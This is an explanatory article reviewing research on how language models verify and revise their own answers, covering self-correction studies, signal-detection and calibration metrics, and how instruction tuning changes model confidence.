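# Why overconfident language models rarely revise their answers: confidence and self-verification accuracy in base models

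## How a language model checks and revises its own answer

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and uses those probabilities to pick one. Nothing in the resulting text shows whether it is true. A user can show the model its own answer and ask whether it is correct, which is called self-verification. The user can then ask for a second attempt, which is called self-correction if the model gets no outside feedback in between. Models tend to label their wrong answers correct as well as their right ones, and they seldom change an answer they have labeled correct.

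Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested self-evaluation in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* with a prompt that included the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" The correct answer is Thomas Jefferson. Suppose a model answers James Monroe, who was the fifth. The user then shows the model the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is correct. If the model outputs "yes", and gives James Monroe again when asked once more for the correct answer, the check has failed to correct the error.

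### Answer, verify, revise

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested this sequence of answering, verifying and revising on 7,227 trivia questions. They used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The first prompt asked for a short answer without reasoning and a confidence rating. For verification, a new prompt showed the model the question and its answer and asked for a single letter, Y or N. For revision, the prompt showed the question, the answer and the letter, and asked the model what it believed the correct answer was. The model ran at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token, so random sampling could not explain a changed answer.

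Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly on its first attempt. When checking its answers, it approved 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. These verdicts largely determined which answers it revised. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged, but only 27% of the wrong answers it had approved. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time.

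These rates imply that, out of 100 wrong answers, Gemma approves about 50 and leaves them unchanged. It flags one but keeps it anyway. It changes the other 49 or so, of which roughly 16 become right and 33 become a different wrong answer. Better detection would address only the errors that Gemma approves. If Gemma flagged all its errors and still fixed a third of those it changed, about two thirds of its wrong answers would still end up wrong.

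Some scoring methods blur this distinction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, sort second attempts into four outcomes: "confident" (right, then right), "unconfident" (right, then wrong), "critical" (wrong, then right) and "stubborn" (wrong, then wrong). A model that swapped Monroe for John Adams would count as "stubborn" even though it changed its answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, count unchanged answers separately from wrong answers that change to other wrong answers, which makes it easier to tell which step failed.

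Experiments also differ in how much of the sequence they make explicit. Yang and colleagues mostly ask the question again, so the model never has to state a verdict. In *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model goes through the whole sequence in one response. It writes a solution, writes a verification of it, and then stops or tries again depending on the verdict.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, test whether a model takes back a wrong answer without being asked to check it. They place the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue from there. In their example, the question asks for a politician born in New York City and the answer is "Hilary Clinton", who was born in Chicago. They kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separate questions, such as where the person was born. The three models they tested,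 all of 7 or 8 billion parameters, still retracted at most about 25% of these answers. Missing knowledge therefore cannot fully explain why the models left answers uncorrected, because they could produce the contradicting fact when asked for it directly.

### Two meanings of "base model"

The term "base model" is common in this literature and has two meanings. The first is a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text, so it may continue a question with an answer or with more questions. The second is a starting model, meaning whatever model a training method begins from. A starting model is often instruction-tuned, which means its developers have already trained it further to follow requests and hold a conversation.

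The S²R paper uses "base model" in both senses. Ma and colleagues tested their training method on "three distinct base models": Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first two are instruction-tuned, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a pretrained model specialised in mathematics. Before any S²R training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 51.0% of a set of 500 mathematics problems, and its instruction-tuned version, which the paper lists separately, solved 83.2%. With a gap this large, it matters which kind of base model a paper tested.

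Papers often use "base model" loosely to include instruction-tuned models. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, label instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models "Base" in their results, and the base model in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) is also an Instruct model. Kumaran and colleagues contrast "base models" with reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer, but both models they studied are instruction-tuned.

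### Three kinds of confidence

"Confidence" is no tidier a word. Researchers measure it in at least three ways.

*Answer log-probability* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token of its answer while writing it, either summed or averaged over the tokens. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low merely because of their length. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses both the sum and the average.

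*P(True)* is the probability a model gives to "true" when a later prompt shows it the question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. This probability shows how close the verdict was, which the verdict alone does not.

*Verbal confidence* is what the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma to pick one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

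A model's answer probability, P(True) and stated confidence can disagree. A model could give "James Monroe" a high probability, assign it a P(True) only slightly above one half, and still describe itself as almost certain. A claim that a model is overconfident means little unless it specifies which of these the researcher measured.

### How the dispute developed

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) and reported encouraging early results. They worked almost entirely with pretrained models, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model answered questions in trivia, arithmetic, word problems, sentence completion and programming, then judged its own answers. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and self-evaluation improved with model size on almost every task. They took this as a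 sign that checking improves faster than answering.

Their results depended on the prompt and the task, though. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was mostly near 50% and poorly matched how often the answers were right. Adding examples improved the match but did less to help P(True) separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. The Monroe prompt does this by listing Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson again and Washington, then asking whether Monroe is correct. The benefit was clear for short answers and smaller for long ones. The models were asked only to judge answers, not to improve them.

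Huang and colleagues did ask, a year later, and the results were bad. Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, and they traced some of those gains to a hidden aid: the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never had the chance to spoil a right one. With that aid, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Without it, performance after two rounds of review looked like this:

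| Model | Test | First answer | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 36.5% |

All the models except GPT-3.5 answered 200 questions per test, so one percentage point is two questions, and GPT-4-Turbo's small drop is very weak evidence of a real decline. With a different review prompt, it ended at 91.0%, one question below its starting score. The small sample doesn't explain Llama-2's much larger drop.

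Some other reported gains came from a weak first prompt. In an earlier paper, self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 on a task of writing text that must include given concepts. When Huang and colleagues moved the full instructions into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" concluded that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". That seems right, but it covers two opposite faults: revising too rarely and revising answers that were already right. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it changed many right answers to wrong ones.

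The wording of the request explains part of this. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, objected that the prompts in that study pushed models towards changing their answers. In their example, a model correctly answers "field" to a question about where to find a snake in tall grass. When prompted to find problems with its answer, it responds that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". When given a neutral request to verify the answer, it keeps "field".

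With neutral prompts and temperature zero, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA no longer collapsed, but in the best case it rose only from 75.92% to 76.49%. Accuracy fell slightly when the model gave no reasoning with its first answer and then stated its verdict before any reasons. These results are decent evidence that a leading prompt does harm, but weak evidence that the model can correct itself. More recently, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction* that self-correction prompts can make models waver even on simple factual questions.

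Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the whole dispute and found that much of it came from researchers testing different things under one name. They divide self-correction into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refinement, and they locate the bottleneck in the feedback. For a fair test of whether a model can improve on its own work, they argue, the first answer has to be the best the model can give with the information available. By that standard they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone produces successful self-correction in general tasks. They did find that it works in three situations:

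- when reliable outside feedback is available, for instance from running a program
- when developers fine-tune a model for self-correction on a large amount of data
- when the task happens to suit it, for instance because the answer breaks up into parts that the model can check one by one

Later results are less negative, but they do not overturn the earlier conclusion. Yang and colleagues tested eleven models and found that a second attempt usually helped a little. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Yang and colleagues, too, suspect that differences in prompts explain some of the disagreement between studies.

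In the Gemma experiment, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It is less clear that this gain passes the fairness test, because the first prompt forbade reasoning, while the second answers often contained some. Part of the gain may therefore come from letting the model write out its reasoning. This does not affect the finding about verification, since Gemma gave its verdicts before the second attempt.

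The bigger change is that Ma and colleagues, among others, now train models directly to verify and correct their answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after such training. Huang and colleagues' results from prompting 2023 models therefore don't show a fixed limit on language models.

### Questions to ask of a model

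Finding out why a particular model keeps its wrong answers requires working through several questions in order, because the later ones rely on measurements from the earlier ones.

1. How often does the model judge its wrong answers to be wrong, and how often does a revision put them right?
2. How confident is it, by which measure, and did instruction tuning change that?
3. Does its confidence decide which answers it revises, or do the two merely go together?
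4. Does it defend an answer because the answer is its own, or would it approve the same answer from anyone?
5. How much of the failure comes from limited ability, and how much would remain in a stronger model?
6. Do models of similar size from other families behave differently?
7. Which prompts or training methods make it revise wrong answers without giving up right ones?

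## Measuring error detection and revision

Measuring how often a model catches and repairs its own errors requires questions with known answers and three records for each question: the first answer, the model's verdict on it, and the second answer. The experimenter scores both answers against the truth and counts each combination. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) adds conditions that are easy to break. Both rounds have to use the same questions and the same scoring rule, and any change to the prompt or decoding settings makes it a different test. Verdicts and second answers also need separate tables, because a verdict shows only whether the model called an answer right.

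Scaled to 1,000 questions, the verdicts that Kumaran and colleagues collected from Gemma look like this:

| | Gemma approves | Gemma flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| First answer wrong | 167 | 78 | 245 |

Some experiments infer error detection from how often a model changes its answers, without asking it to judge them. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compares how often five models changed wrong answers and right ones. On a task with objective answers, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but their accuracy barely changed. On a subjective rating task, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. This method is easy to run, but it cannot distinguish a model that misses an error from one that would flag the error but keep its answer.

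### Why verification accuracy misleads

Verification accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the truth, can be higher for a model that detects no errors than for one that detects most of its errors. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and approves every answer scores 90%. Suppose another model, also right 90% of the time, approves 90% of its right answers and flags 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 verdicts, 81 + 6 = 87 are correct, so it scores only 87%, even though it is the only one of the two whose verdicts help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

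Four other measures avoid this problem, at least in part. The figures come from the Gemma table:

- The error detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the model flags: 78 of 245, or 32%.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it approves: 167 of 245, or 68%.
- Precision is the share of approved answers that are right: 740 of 907, or about 82%.
- Verifier gain is precision minus the accuracy of all first answers: about 6 percentage points.

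The error detection rate should be reported with the share of correct answers the model approves, since a model that flags every answer detects every error. Verifier gain is correctly zero for a model that approves every answer, but it also depends on how much room there is to improve. A perfect verifier adds 50 percentage points for a model that is right half the time and 10 for one that is right 90% of the time.

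Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, designed a metric called verifier gain to predict how much rejection sampling helps, where a model keeps producing answers until a verifier approves one. They tested it on 144 pairings of answering and verifying models, with up to ten attempts per question. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three.

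The prediction can still fail when questions differ a lot in difficulty. Suppose a model always answers one question correctly and another correctly 1% of the time, and its verifier approves every right answer and flags 90% of the wrong ones. Precision across both questions is 91%, so the predicted gain is about 40 points. But resampling until the verifier approves an answer gets the hard question right 9% of the time, so accuracy rises by only about 4 points.

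If the model gives a graded score such as P(True), the experimenter can also compute AUROC, the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off the model uses to choose between yes and no. Suppose P(True) is always above 0.9 for right answers and between 0.7 and 0.8 for wrong ones. The AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but a model that answers yes whenever P(True) exceeds 0.5 approves every wrong answer. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) points out that two models with the same AUROC can have very different cut-offs and need different remedies.

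### Sensitivity and criterion

A model may accept its own errors because it has little evidence that separates them from its correct answers. Or it may have that evidence but still accept nearly every answer. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each cause.

The theory assumes that every answer comes with some amount of evidence that it is right. Across right answers this evidence follows a bell curve centred on d′/2, and across wrong answers a bell curve centred on −d′/2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres, d′, is the sensitivity. The model says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold c, the response criterion. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) writes out the same model for a recognition memory task. Applied to self-verification, it gives

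H = share of right answers approved = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = share of wrong answers approved = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Writing z for the inverse of Φ and solving for the two unknowns gives the formulas that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A criterion (c) of zero favours neither answer, and a negative one indicates a bias towards saying yes. Gemma's rounded rates of 98% and 68% give a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about −1.3. Kumaran and colleagues report 1.67 and −1.34. They call this criterion "conservative", but the usual term for a negative c is "liberal".

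With the same d′ of 1.67 but a criterion of zero, Gemma would flag about 80% of its errors instead of 32%, and about 20% of its right answers instead of 2%. Its verification accuracy would fall slightly, from 82% to 80%. Much of Gemma's failure to flag errors therefore looks like a bias toward accepting its answers, but removing that bias would expose about 150 right answers to needless revision in every 1,000 answers overall.

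These estimates are rough because the theory is only roughly true of language models. Cacioli used answer log-probability as the evidence and found that the curves for right and wrong answers had unequal spreads in all 42 conditions tested. If the evidence behind verdicts also has unequal spreads, a d′ computed from a single pair of rates will change somewhat with the criterion.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which models judged whether texts were AI-written. The prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as either 20% or 80%. Raising the stated share moved the criterion (c) towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer, so the criterion could not move. Sensitivity (d′) changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. This is decent support for treating d′ and c as separate. It also means that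 c depends on the prompt as well as the model.

Extreme rates also make d′ and c hard to interpret. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), the hit rate H was so close to 100% that z(H) stayed near 2.75 throughout. Both d′ and c therefore varied only with the false-alarm rate F and could no longer separate ability from response bias. The same problem arises in self-verification whenever a model approves almost all of its correct answers.

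For a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of yes responses and 1 to the total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does. If a model approves all of 900 right answers and all of 100 wrong ones, this fix produces a d′ of about 0.68, even though the model's verdicts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The 0.68 comes entirely from the unequal group sizes, so a reported d′ needs the raw counts beside it.

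### Confidence Level and Critique Score

Yang and colleagues defined two measures for second answers in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. Confidence Level (CL) is the probability that the second answer is right, given that the first was right. Critique Score (CS) is the probability that the second answer is right, given that the first was wrong. Despite its name, CL measures how often correct answers stay correct, not the confidence a model states. Zhang (2026) reports the same quantities in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* as a harm rate (1 − CL) and a recovery rate (CS), and Reitich reports them as corruption and correction rates.

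Let Acc1 be the accuracy of the first answers and Acc2 that of the second. A second answer can be right after a right first answer, which happens with probability Acc1·CL, or after a wrong one, which happens with probability (1 − Acc1)·CS. No question can fall under both, so the probabilities add up:

Acc2 = Acc1·CL + (1 − Acc1)·CS

Two hypothetical models both answer correctly 60% of the time on the first try. Model A has a CL of 0.95 and a CS of 0.10, so its second answers are right 0.57 + 0.04 = 61% of the time. Model B has a CL of 0.85 and a CS of 0.40, which gives 0.51 + 0.16 = 67%. Model B changes three times as many right answers to wrong ones as Model A does, but it corrects four times as many wrong answers.

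The ranking depends on the starting point. If both models began at 90% with the same CL and CS, A would fall to 86.5% and B to 80.5%. Accuracy rises only when the repaired answers outnumber the spoiled ones, that is, when

CS / (1 − CL) > Acc1 / (1 − Acc1)

Reitich notes that the right-hand side rises steeply, from 3 at an accuracy of 75% to 19 at 95%. A model that starts at 95% and changes more than one in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones loses accuracy even if it corrects every wrong answer. Strong models can therefore look bad at self-correction simply because they have few errors to correct.

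CL and CS can't be calculated from accuracy before and after revision alone. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round. Reitich shows that GPT-4 could have corrected anywhere from none of its 9 wrong answers, while spoiling 8 right ones, to all 9, while spoiling 17, so its CS could be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Accuracy can also rise sharply even when the model spoils some of its right answers. When Zhang had Llama-3.1-8B revise its answers to 1,319 GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. The model corrected 381 wrong answers but spoiled 44 of its 230 right ones.

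To compare models with different starting accuracies, Yang and colleagues rescale Acc2 so that Acc1² becomes 0 and 2Acc1 − Acc1² becomes 1. A score of 0.5 means accuracy did not change. Model A scores 0.52 and model B scores 0.65. These end points assume that CL is never below Acc1 and CS is never above it, which is often true but not guaranteed. Zhang's Llama result scores about 1.4 because its CS of 35% is twice its starting accuracy.

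### Repeated correction

A user can ask for a third and a fourth attempt. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out where accuracy ends up if CL and CS stay the same in every round. Each round then applies the same formula:

new accuracy = old accuracy·CL + (1 − old accuracy)·CS

Accuracy stops changing when the old and new values are equal. Calling that value L,

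L = L·CL + (1 − L)·CS, so L·(1 − CL + CS) = CS, and L = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

The limit L is 0.10/0.15, or about 67%, for model A and 0.40/0.55, or about 73%, for model B. Subtracting L from both sides of the formula shows that each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by CL − CS, which is 0.85 for A and 0.45 for B. After five rounds, B is almost at its limit at 72.5%, while A has only reached 63.7%.

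The paper calls the limit an upper bound, but a model that starts above it will fall towards it. This happened to Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K with the prompt "Are you sure?"

To test the theory, the experimenters measured the starting accuracy, CL and CS in a single round and used them to predict accuracy in the next rounds. They then ran five rounds, averaging five sampled answers per question. The measured accuracy closely matched the prediction in the combinations they tried, drawn from eight models and eight datasets. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, they also measured CL and CS in each round and found them nearly constant. When they set the starting accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%, accuracy always converged to the same value. This convergence is weaker evidence for constant rates than it seems, because the average would also converge to the same value from any starting point if each question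 had its own rates and its own limit.

Assuming a constant repair rate across rounds is reasonable for a single question, because the model saw only its latest answer in these experiments. The average rate over a whole dataset can still change, because the easy repairs happen first. Suppose a model has 40 wrong answers, of which it can repair 20 with a probability of 0.8 each and can never repair the rest. Its CS is 0.40 in the first round. That leaves four repairable errors and 20 that it cannot repair, so its CS falls to about 0.13 in the second round.

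This seems to matter in practice. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of three frontier models repeatedly repairing their own programs, found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task. Those models received feedback, so the study doesn't directly test the theory. Reitich gave one model another's worked solutions to arithmetic problems and used average rates to predict its accuracy on new problems. The predictions were off by less than one percentage point when the mix of difficulty stayed the same, and by about seven when it changed. Using separate rates for each level of difficulty cut the seven-point error to about four.

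Decoding at temperature zero breaks the assumption more directly. If a model sees only its latest answer and keeps it, the next prompt is identical and produces the same output, so the model should keep that answer in every later round.

### Choices that change the result

With random sampling, a change between the first and second answer may be due to chance. Suppose an experimenter asks each question twice and never shows the model its first answer. The model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% on the other half. Accuracy is 60% on both attempts, yet CL is 75% and CS is 37.5%. This CS is close to model B's, even though the model never saw an answer to correct. A study that uses random sampling needs this kind of run as a baseline. Setting the temperature to zero may not remove the variation in commercial models, since Liu and colleagues found that GPT models could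 still vary their answers.

Temperature also affects the verdicts. In the same study, raising it reduced GPT-3.5's gains from self-correction even when the first answers stayed fixed, but hardly affected GPT-4. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5 giving its verdict before its reasons, when yes and no are still close in probability. This is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways. Temperature also changes more than the criterion. As Cacioli raised it from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion became less liberal, the AUROC of answer log-probability rose, and accuracy fell. For the pretrained Llama-3-8B, accuracy on trivia questions dropped from 59.2% to 33.6%.

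Where the first answer appears in the prompt can matter as much as whether it appears. Reitich had Llama 3.2 write four answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems and had Qwen 2.5 choose one. When Llama's original answer was first in the list, Qwen chose it 79% of the time. Shuffling the list reduced this to 28%, but Qwen still chose whichever answer came first 67.5% of the time. The number of correct choices changed by only five. This evidence is indirect, because choosing among another model's answers isn't self-correction, but it suggests that some apparent preference for a first answer is really a preference for its position in the list.

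The wording of the request changes CL and CS, and neutral wording is hard to achieve. Liu and colleagues tried three sets of prompts on six benchmarks. GPT-4's first answers averaged 89.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 80.5% when the prompt told it to find problems, and to 86.7% when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. Only wording that avoided both terms produced a small gain, to 89.7%. Zhang gave eleven models five prompts for revising the same first answers to yes/no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the one labeled neutral lowered it the least. But that prompt told the models not to change an answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it, which favours keeping the first answer.

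Another choice is whether to request a second answer every time or only after the model flags an error. Kumaran and colleagues requested one every time, so Gemma could also change answers it had approved. If Gemma had revised only the answers it flagged, its CS would have been roughly 10% instead of 16%, and its CL would have been at least about 98%.

The scoring rule can produce a result by itself. In one of Zhang's runs, OLMo-3-7B had to reply KEEP or CHANGE, and it got 533 problems right both before and after revision. The model explicitly chose KEEP 869 times, and the scoring rule filled in KEEP by default another 432 times, so the identical scores don't show that the model always chose to keep its answers. For Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy after revision was 37.1% under such a rule and 0% when Zhang scored the text of the proposed answer directly.

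Percentages in published tables may also have different denominators. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports changes as shares of all questions. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed answers from right to wrong on 13.25% of the questions. Only 35% of its first answers were right, so it lost 38% of its right answers, which gives a CL of 62%. On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, no model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the questions. Stav and colleagues suggest that easy checking may explain the difference, but the test procedures also differed. The puzzles used a two-step test, while the reasoning problems used a three-step test in which the model had to write a critique before revising.

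## How confident models are before and after instruction tuning

Pretrained models are far too confident when asked to state how sure they are as a percentage, but the probabilities they assign to their answers often match the share of those answers that are correct. Instruction-tuned versions of the same models usually do worse on both measures.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts answers into bins by confidence, typically ten bins of ten percentage points each. The gap in a bin is the absolute difference between its average confidence and the share of its answers that are right. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

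ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence averages 95%, and 45 of those answers (75%) are right. On the other 40 its confidence averages 65%, and 26 (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so underconfidence raises it as much as overconfidence does. It also doesn't show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model rates every option of a four-option question at 25%, its ECE is zero, but its ratings don't help pick an answer. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is more informative here. Those ratings would score 0.1875, while perfect ratings would score 0.

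### Six models before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They counted the most probable letter as the model's answer when measuring accuracy. For calibration they used the probabilities of all four letters, each as the model's confidence in that option. They ran each tuned model twice: once with the plain prompt they gave the pretrained model, and once with its chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. This separates the effect of the training from the effect of the format. The ECEs were:

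| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning added 0.13 to the ECE and the chat template added another 0.03, so most of the harm to calibration comes from the training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B, tuning and the template together made the ECE almost seven times as high.

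Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models for their confidence. They presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and measured P(True), a stated percentage, or a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The average ECEs across the six models were:

| Version | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
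| Tuned, chat template, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Tuned, chat template, answer in the user's turn | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the models rated each option separately here, whereas the probabilities of the four letters could not add up to more than 100%. Only one option in four is right, so a model that claimed 100% for every option would have an ECE of 0.75. Figures for the pretrained models can be compared within this table because those models judged the same options with both methods. Their ECE was about four times as high for percentages as for P(True). One plausible reason is that pretraining teaches a model how people express certainty, and people who write "90%" are not right nine times in ten.

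P(True) can be well calibrated and still be nearly useless for finding wrong answers. Pretrained Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of only 0.02, but its Brier score was 0.188, almost exactly what it would get by rating every option at 25%. Pretrained Llama 3.1 70B had a similar ECE but a much lower Brier score, 0.099, so its P(True) did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Every tuned model had a higher ECE than its pretrained version on all three measures, with or without the template. The template had mixed effects. It improved the P(True) calibration of Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen3 models.

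### Higher confidence in the model's "own" answer

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment in which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 16 points with P(True), 18 points with percentages and 27 points with phrases. The researchers call this ownership bias. All six models showed it on all three measures, but its size ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's percentages to 46 points for Qwen3 30B's phrases.

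The direction is surprising because tuned models also tend to agree with the user (sycophancy), which alone would make them more confident in the user's answer.

The experiment tests the effect of labeling an answer as the model's own more than the effect of the model having produced it. The experimenters put all four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, so the model would not have chosen most of these answers. One prompt also asked about "your answer" while the other asked about "the answer", which could explain some of the gap.

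The effect also appears outside multiple choice. The average gaps ranged from about 8 to 20 points on GSM8K, on questions that invite common misconceptions, and on MMLU questions without the answer options. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the gaps ranged from 8 to 22 points, depending on the measure.

The proposed fix is to present the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence, which requires no training. When confidence was measured with phrases, this brought the average ECE below that of the pretrained models. When it was measured with P(True), the ECE was still about twice the pretrained level. Confidence in the four options of one question should add up to 100%, but the total still averaged between 135% and 243% with the answers in the user's turn, compared with between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn.

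Moving the answer to the user's turn also lowers confidence in right answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no clear difference between its effects on right and wrong answers, so it may change how readily a verifier accepts answers more than how well it tells right from wrong. For Qwen3 4B, the move lowered P(True) by 16 points but left the ECE at 0.21, presumably because underconfidence replaced overconfidence. Separate tests are needed to show whether the same bias stops models from correcting their own errors.

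### Why pretraining produces calibrated answers

A multiple-choice answer is a single token, so its probability is unusually easy to interpret. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used a measure that also works for longer answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. Nearly all the pretrained models they tested were well calibrated when answering in a word or a sentence, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

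Their explanation starts from the penalty that pretraining minimises, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct text. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. If everything else counts as one alternative, the average penalty is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the penalty to its minimum, 0.673. Training should therefore remove the mismatch, as long as the correction is easy to learn. It is easy to learn only if the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. Among Qwen2.5 models tested on GSM8K, those that could learn this prediction more easily were also better calibrated.

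A reward for right answers works differently. If the model gives its favourite answer with probability q and the alternative otherwise, its expected reward in the same example is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1, so a model gets the most reward by always giving the same answer, even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

Pretrained models are not always well calibrated, though. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had pretrained models score the free-form answers of their tuned versions by average token probability. On trivia questions, the ECE was between 0.03 and 0.11 for three model families, compared with 0.17 to 0.34 when the tuned models scored their own answers. On three harder sets of factual questions, the pretrained models' scores still had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.32.

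### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training then raises the probability of responses that people prefer. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), learn directly from pairs of responses, while others use a reward model, a second model trained to predict which response people would prefer. Some developers also add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

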